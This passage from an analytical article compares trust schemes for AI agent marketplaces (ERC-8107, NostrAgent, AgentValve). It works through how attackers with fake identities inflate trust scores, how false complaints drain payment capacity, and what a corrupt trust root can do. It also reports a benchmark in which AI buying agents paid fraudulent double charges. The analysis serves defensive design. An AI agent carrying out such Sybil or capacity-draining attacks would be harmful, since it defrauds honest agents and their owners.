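GnuPG would reject T's key in the same graph, because A has never said it trusts M to introduce others. ERC-8107 has no separate setting for this. Bryan explains that the level on an edge acts as trust in an agent's judgement when the path continues through that agent, and as acceptance of the agent itself when the path ends there. If C vouches for M because M translates well, that endorsement also lets M introduce strangers to A.

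Separate subjects do not solve this, because the registry checks every edge of a path against the same subject. A could use one subject for translating and another for judging translators, and check the two parts of a path separately, but A would have to write that rule itself.

The standard allows stricter checks. With a limit of two edges, which Bryan suggests as a defence against Sybil attacks, A admits B, C, D and M but not T, so M cannot introduce anyone by endorsement. However, the owner of an ENS name can point it at any account, so M could still point its name at T's account, and a check based on accounts would then admit T under M's name.

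Anchors can help if the organiser chooses careful ones. If B is the only anchor, D gets in and M and T do not. But the gate would also reject B and C, because an anchor must be on the path between A and the applicant. If A chose C as the anchor instead, M and T would get in and D would not.

### Withdrawing an endorsement and denying an agent

ERC-8107 originally used `None` both for withdrawing an endorsement and for distrust. In the proposal's public discussion, reviewer SergeevDmitry pointed out that distrust could fail to keep an agent out. If user 1 distrusts user 3 but trusts user 2, and user 2 trusts user 3, then user 3 can still get in through user 2.

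Bryan first proposed that a None from the gatekeeper should block every path through the agent that received it. Another reviewer, Revinand, objected that this would give too much power to the helpers who manage ENS names for their owners. These helpers can already withdraw endorsements, and the rule would let them ban agents too. Owners also could not stop endorsing an agent without banning it.

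Bryan therefore separated withdrawal from denial. Withdrawal removes one endorsement and leaves other paths unchanged. A denial means an agent refuses to rely on another agent at all, no matter who else vouches for it. Only the owner of a name can issue or lift a denial.

If A denies M, every path from A that includes M fails, and T can no longer gain A's trust through M's side of the graph. Denying only T would achieve much less, because M could have a fake agent endorse the same translator under a new name. A denial works best at the cut, where the attacker has to deceive another honest agent to get around it.

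B's denial of M does not protect A in this graph, because A's path to M runs through C. The denial blocks only paths on which B would endorse M and paths for which B is the gatekeeper. On Scuttlebutt, a block by someone A follows can keep an account out or at least limit its influence. Bryan chose the narrower rule partly so that one agent cannot veto another's decisions. M cannot exploit this rule to exclude honest agents from A's other paths, but A benefits from B's warning only if it reads the warning and acts on it.

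Old signatures can also undo a withdrawal of trust. An endorsement takes effect when someone submits it to the registry, which may be long after the endorser signed it. Suppose Alice signs a Full endorsement of Bob, then withdraws her trust before anyone has submitted the signature. Anyone with a copy can still submit it and put the endorsement into effect. Each endorsement carries a serial number, so Alice can prevent this by cancelling all unused signatures up to a chosen number, but this also cancels any she wanted to keep.

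Trust can also pass to a new owner without a new endorsement. ERC-8107 attaches trust to the name, so someone who buys a trusted name, or registers it after it lapses, inherits its endorsements. Bryan recommends that endorsements for important purposes expire within 90 days. ERC-8004 has a similar weakness because its agent identities are tokens that owners can sell, and ratings are tied to the agent's number. In either system, an attacker with money could buy a trusted identity without deceiving any endorser.

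ERC-8107 was still under review in October 2026. It has a working reference implementation and more than 200 tests, but neither the specification nor its public discussion identifies a registry in regular use. So there is no field evidence yet of how carefully agents would endorse one another, or how many honest strangers they could reach through endorsements.

### How NostrAgent adds up paths

*NostrAgent*, whose formula appeared in the first section, increases the trust score with each additional path. An agent signs a statement that another has an ability, such as weather forecasting, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A path contributes the product of its confidences, halved once for every edge. In the formula, this contribution represents the chance that the path is right, and the trust score represents the chance that at least one path is right.

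This makes sense when the paths share no edges. If both B and C endorsed D with full confidence, D would have two such paths, each contributing 0.25, for a combined score of 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. A second honest endorser adds evidence that ERC-8107 cannot reflect.

The formula gives wrong scores when paths share edges, which is why T's score in the example graph rises from 0.06 with one fake to 0.72 with twenty.

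*NostrAgent* acknowledges that shared edges inflate scores, and gives a limit of 1/16 for the error when two paths of two edges share one of them. The limit is correct for that case. With full confidence, each path contributes 0.25, and the formula gives 0.4375. If each edge has an independent chance of 0.5 of being sound, the chance that at least one path holds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.375

The difference is 0.0625, or 1/16.

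It does not cover the example graph, where twenty longer paths share two edges. The shared part, from A through C to M, holds with a chance of 0.5² = 0.25. Each fake then provides its own pair of edges from M to T. Counting the shared part only once gives

0.25 × (1 − 0.75²⁰) ≈ 0.249

The formula therefore overstates T's score by about 0.48, more than seven times the published limit. The error grows as M adds fakes. With a hundred fakes, the formula gives T a score of 0.998, while the corrected score can never exceed M's own score of 0.25.

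To discourage this, NostrAgent assumes a minimum payment of 1,000 satoshis for each identity. A satoshi is one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so the payment would be $1 if a bitcoin cost $100,000. In the example graph, five fake identities are enough to put T ahead of D, and eleven put it ahead of B, whom A endorses directly. At that bitcoin price, eleven identities would cost $11.

That is far more than the few cents that twenty fake ratings would cost on Base, but it may not deter an attacker that expects to steal more than $11. M can also reuse the same fakes to promote any number of other agents, which lowers the cost per agent. The trust formula does not include payments, so another part of the system must ensure that every identity in the graph has paid.

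In tests of the prototype, an attacker reached a score of 0.48 with a ring of five fake identities, which cost 5,000 satoshis, and 0.998 with a ring of twenty.

The prototype ran with five agents on a private test network, using test money. In another test, three public Nostr relays accepted its messages, but it could not reach two others. The researchers did not measure how much shared edges inflate scores in a real graph. Adding up every path also takes time. A query took 3 milliseconds in a random graph of 100 agents and 2.4 seconds in one of 500 agents with more connections each.

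### One path or many

The table compares the three systems on the example graph. Each endorsement counts as a rating of 100 under ERC-8004 and has the highest strength in the other two.

| Agent | ERC-8004, all reviewers | NostrAgent | ERC-8107, up to five edges | ERC-8107, up to two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 (1 rating) | 0.50 | Accepted | Accepted |
| D | 100 (1 rating) | 0.25 | Accepted | Accepted |
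| M | 100 (1 rating) | 0.25 | Accepted | Accepted |
| T, with one fake | 100 (1 rating) | 0.06 | Accepted | Rejected |
| T, with twenty fakes | 100 (20 ratings) | 0.72 | Accepted | Rejected |

With its default settings, ERC-8107 accepts T whether there is one fake or twenty. NostrAgent rightly gives T a low score when only one long path leads to it. If A required a score of 0.2, it would accept D but reject T until M had created four fakes.

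The single-path rule is therefore most dangerous when A's endorsements lead to many agents, since any of them could mistakenly endorse an attacker. Suppose paths from A lead to 50 honest agents, and each has an independent 2% chance of having endorsed an attacker. The chance that at least one has done so is about 64%. A lower limit on path length reduces this risk, but it also reduces the number of honest strangers A can find.

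Bryan suggests that applications could require several independent paths and check each one separately. In the example graph, this would reject T but also D, like the other rules that require two endorsers. NostrAgent could instead count shared edges once, which would keep T's score no higher than M's. D and M would still have equal scores, because from A's position each has one endorser and nothing in the graph shows that C was deceived.

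If A accepts M or T by mistake, neither rule limits how much A can lose to it. AgentValve addresses this problem for payments.

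## AgentValve: payments limited by paths of trust

AgentValve (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) is a payment protocol that limits how much money honest agents can lose when the endorsements they rely on are wrong, whereas most of the systems described so far are meant to help A judge whether T is trustworthy. It is intended for open markets where AI agents pay sellers without human review and where ratings, like those under ERC-8004, cost almost nothing to fake. Every endorsement has a capacity in money, and A can pay T only if the endorsement paths from A to T have enough unused capacity.

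### Ostra and Bazaar

The idea comes from research on spam. In 2008 Mislove, Post and colleagues built *Ostra*, a system much like the one Levien had sketched for messages. Users form a network of friends, and each friendship can carry a debt of a few credits. To write to a stranger, a sender needs a chain of friends with credit to spare. Ostra reserves one credit on each link until the recipient says whether the message was welcome. If it was unwelcome, the sender owes a credit to the first friend in the chain, who owes one to the next, and so on, so the people in the middle end up no worse off.

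Spammers soon run out of credit with their real friends, however many fake identities they create. Debts shrink by 10% a day, so an honest user who occasionally annoys someone is not permanently blocked. In a simulation on a network of 446,181 YouTube users, about 1% of whom sent spam, the others received an average of 0.22 unwanted messages each per week.

Three years later, Post, Shah and Mislove applied the method to online marketplaces in *Bazaar*. They cite an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented good feedback and stole more than $717,000. In Bazaar, a link's capacity is the total value of the successful sales between two users. A sale goes ahead only if the maximum flow between buyer and seller covers the price. Bazaar then puts capacity equal to the price on hold until the buyer gives feedback, so a seller cannot cheat dozens of buyers before the first complaint arrives. A group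 of cheats can steal no more than the value of its past honest trade with outsiders, however many accounts it opens.

Using 90 days of sales in five categories on eBay's British site, Post and colleagues estimated that Bazaar would have flagged about £165,000 worth of sales that drew negative feedback, or 36% of all such sales. It would also have wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of good sales, depending on the category. The estimate for good sales left out users with fewer than five transactions, who are the most likely to lack links.

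Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012) showed in *Canal* that Ostra, Bazaar and SumUp all work by moving credit across a network. They knew of no real service that used any of the three, and blamed the computing time required. Bazaar needed more than six seconds of processor time for an average check on a large network.

### A payment step by step

AgentValve keeps its graph in a smart contract and measures capacity in the currency that agents pay with, such as a digital dollar. Most capacity comes from purchases. If C pays M $10 and reports that the work was good, C's edge to M grows by $10. As in ERC-8107, C's satisfaction with M's work also lets M introduce strangers to other agents.

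Suppose A's edge to C has a capacity of $50 and C's edge to M has one of $10. M has given every edge on its side a capacity of $1,000, which it can do by passing money between its own agents. T charges $8 for a translation.

1. A asks a pathfinder, a service that searches the graph, for a route. The route may combine several paths, provided that none exceeds a maximum length and that together they carry $8. Here the pathfinder returns a single path from A through C, M and F1 to T.
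2. A submits the route, and the contract rejects it unless every edge on it has $8 of unused capacity.
3. In one step, the contract sends $8 to T and reserves $8 of capacity on each of the four edges. No other payment can use that capacity in the meantime.
4. A reports on the work, and the contract releases the reserved capacity or destroys it.

| | A's edge to C | C's edge to M | A's edge to T |
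|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $50 | $10 | None |
| Before A gives feedback | $42 free, $8 reserved | $2 free, $8 reserved | None |
| After good feedback | $50 | $10 | $8 |
| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $50 | $10 | None |
| After bad feedback | $42 | $2 | None |

C's mistake also costs C something if A complains, since A can then send less money through C or to C itself.

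T keeps the $8 whatever A reports. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that in most current deployments, the user of an AI agent pays in advance and bears the remaining risk. The paper proposes a standard for escrow (holding the payment until the job is done), collateral and refunds. AgentValve leaves the risk with the buyer but limits its size.

### Why fakes do not raise the limit

Every payment from an honest agent to M, a fake or T has to cross C's edge to M and reserve at least its own value there. If C tries to pay F2 $5 while A's $8 payment is awaiting feedback, the contract rejects the new payment because only $2 of the edge's $10 capacity is free. Such payments awaiting feedback can therefore never total more than $10. Even if M added ten thousand fakes with million-dollar edges, this limit would stay the same, because payments to them would still have to cross C's edge.

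With several attack edges, the same argument gives

possible loss ≤ Σ (aₑ + rₑ)

where the sum runs over every edge e from an honest agent to one of the attacker's, aₑ is the edge's unused capacity and rₑ its reserved capacity. Zhang and colleagues call this property cut-bounded exposure. All honest agents share the limit, so A alone might lose the whole $10.

### Draining capacity with false complaints

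Because a complaint destroys capacity along the whole route, a dishonest buyer can use complaints to damage honest agents. Suppose A's edge to B and B's edge to D each have a capacity of $50. The dishonest buyer, M, pays A $5 for a small job and praises the work, which gives M an edge to A worth $5. M then buys something from D for $5, along a route through A and B, and falsely complains. The contract destroys $5 of capacity on each of the three edges. Two of these, A to B and B to D, connect honest agents, so the honest agents lose $10 of capacity among themselves.

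Let H be the largest number of edges allowed in a path, and let P be the total that the attacker has paid to honest sellers. The damage has a limit for three reasons:

- The attacker gets an edge to an honest agent only by paying that agent and praising its work. Selling to honest agents does not create one. The capacity of all such entry edges, added up over time, is therefore at most P.
- A path from the attacker has to use an entry edge before it can reach any edge between honest agents. That leaves at most H − 1 of its edges between honest agents.
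- A false complaint about a payment of x thus destroys at most (H − 1)x between honest agents, and it also destroys at least x of entry capacity.

All the attacker's complaints together can therefore destroy at most

(H − 1) × P

New buyers can make a first purchase without an entry edge. The bound still holds because a false complaint about that purchase destroys no more capacity than the buyer has just paid. With H = 6, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $500 of honest capacity.

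This overstates the danger somewhat, because it ignores part of the attacker's spending. M paid $5 each to A and D, so it spent $10 to destroy $10. An attacker can do better by buying from itself along a route through honest agents, since it then gets the second payment back. But the last edge of that route leads back to the attacker, so at most H − 2 edges run between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a tighter factor, the larger of 1 and H − 2. They also report a test on an artificial chain in which the damage was exactly H − 1 times the payment. The two results are compatible only if the test left out one of the payments or counted an edge leading back to the attacker.

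The attack may cost much less than P, because the attacker receives real services for its money and the capacity created by a sale remains even if the seller gives a refund.

The harm also depends on which edges the attacker drains. In a graph that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum payments, removing the most central edge disconnected 11.8% of the pairs of agents that could previously reach each other, while removing a random edge disconnected 0.3% on average. Removing the most central 1% of edges disconnected 36%.

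An attacker can also block honest payments without complaining. It makes a purchase, gives no feedback until the deadline releases the capacity, and then reserves the same capacity again. If it buys from itself, it loses only the transaction fees. Zhang and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this problem but leave it for future work.

### Tests on Ethereum data

The Ethereum graph covers payments from 29 January to 2 August 2026 between owners of agents registered under ERC-8004. It has 1,055 owners and 1,628 edges, with a median capacity of about $12. Zhang and colleagues treated every past payment as if the buyer had been satisfied, so the graph probably overstates how much the owners trust each other.

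They marked five parts of this graph as hostile and attached up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The possible loss did not exceed the capacity of the edges leading into each part. Two rules that added up everybody's feedback would have allowed losses 10,000 times as large. The result for AgentValve follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as designed.

A payment over one direct edge cost $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, depending on the price of computation on Ethereum. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the common case, because 87% of the payments in their data went to someone the buyer had paid before. Paying a stranger takes a longer path, and one with eight edges cost about $0.11 to $0.56. Feedback added roughly one to seven cents. These fees would be small for a $50 translation, but the agent transactions in *Anduin*'s data averaged about nine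 cents.

Most strangers in the Ethereum graph could not pay each other, because only 1.8% of pairs had any route between them. Among 100 connected pairs, with payments of up to $12, 41 payments succeeded under a limit of six edges and four paths, and 50 succeeded under a limit of ten edges and eight paths. Forty-four would have failed whatever the limits. If these pairs are typical, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen pairs could make such a payment. In an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six edges each, every payment succeeded under the looser limits. But raising the limit from six edges to ten also raises the bound on false complaints from five times P to nine times P.

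Real markets may stay sparse for some time. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain. It classed 21% as fictitious, such as payments from an account to itself, and another 64% as transfers within groups of linked accounts. Payments among an attacker's own accounts would not raise the limit in AgentValve, but they would not create capacity between honest strangers either. Of 811 payment addresses that sellers listed in the main x402 catalogue, only 249 had ever earned at least $10.

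### Trust roots and newcomers

A new seller has no satisfied customers and therefore no capacity. AgentValve lets it buy some from a trust root, which the system assumes is honest. A seller that pays a non-refundable fee of $10 gets an edge worth $10 from the root, if the root's budget allows it. Nobody checks the seller's work. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a root, from any seller to which the root has enough capacity.

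An attacker that pays $10 for the chance to steal $10 makes no profit if its victim complains. But the fee is hard on honest newcomers. In AgentValve, a new translator who wants a $500 contract has to pay $500 or work up to it through smaller jobs. Bazaar would instead let the newcomer's friends vouch for them, or take a deposit and return it later. A rich attacker could also use up the roots' budgets before honest newcomers get any capacity.

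The loss limit fails if a trust root is dishonest. A buyer doesn't need an edge to a root to make its first purchase through it, so no capacity limits how far the buyer relies on the root. A corrupt root could build large edges to M's fakes by paying them and praising their work, which would expose every new buyer that purchased from the fakes through that root.

### Fraud that nobody reports

The $10 limit in the example applies at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. After a complaint, M can earn new capacity through honest work, or buy it, and then cheat again. Each dollar M steals still requires about a dollar of honest sales or fees, but only if the victims complain.

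If a victim says nothing, the contract treats the feedback as neutral and restores the capacity. Suppose M steals $10 at a time, and each victim complains with probability q. M can then expect to steal

10 / q

dollars before it runs out of capacity, which is $20 if half the victims complain and $100 if a tenth do. Mistaken praise is worse, because it adds capacity. If A pays T $10, then $20, then $40 and praises three translations with hidden errors, the amount honest agents could lose at once rises from $10 to $80.

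AI agents do miss fraud. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models 80 buying tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Nine models fell for a trap at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The tasks did not include giving feedback, but an agent that overlooks a double charge is unlikely to complain about it.

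Some bad deals are hard for any buyer to detect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees, and people represented by a weaker model got worse deals. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those people did not know they were losing out. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) estimates that sellers who charge for computation the buyer cannot see could inflate the bill by a factor of 35 to 3,213. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to find errors, but it would also tie up capacity for longer. It might still be too short, because a mistranslated clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later.

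Even a buyer that notices a fraud has little reason to report it. A complaint does not bring the money back, and it costs a small fee and reduces the capacity of the buyer's own edges, such as A's edge to C. If A says nothing and avoids T, it loses neither. Post and colleagues argue that this loss of capacity discourages false complaints in Bazaar, but it discourages true ones too. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest agents report truthfully and on time, and do not test what happens when agents act in their own interest.

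### Harms with no price

AgentValve limits what A can lose in payments, but a bad purchase can do damage far beyond its price. An $8 translation with one wrong clause could lead to a lawsuit against A's owner, and T could leak the confidential contracts it received. Using what an agent buys can also cost far more than buying it. In Chen and colleagues' research tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on running the model, so a misleading purchase could waste hundreds of times its price.

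A limit on payments also doesn't restrict free goods. The malicious skills on ClawHub and the backdoored xz release were free to download, so installing them would have required no capacity.

A could set its own rule and require capacity equal to the damage a seller might do. For example, it might require $5,000 of capacity between itself and a translator before showing that translator a confidential contract. That would exclude T, which A can reach only through C's $10 edge to M. But it would also exclude D, whom A can reach only through edges worth $50, and almost every other honest translator who had not already done thousands of dollars' worth of work.
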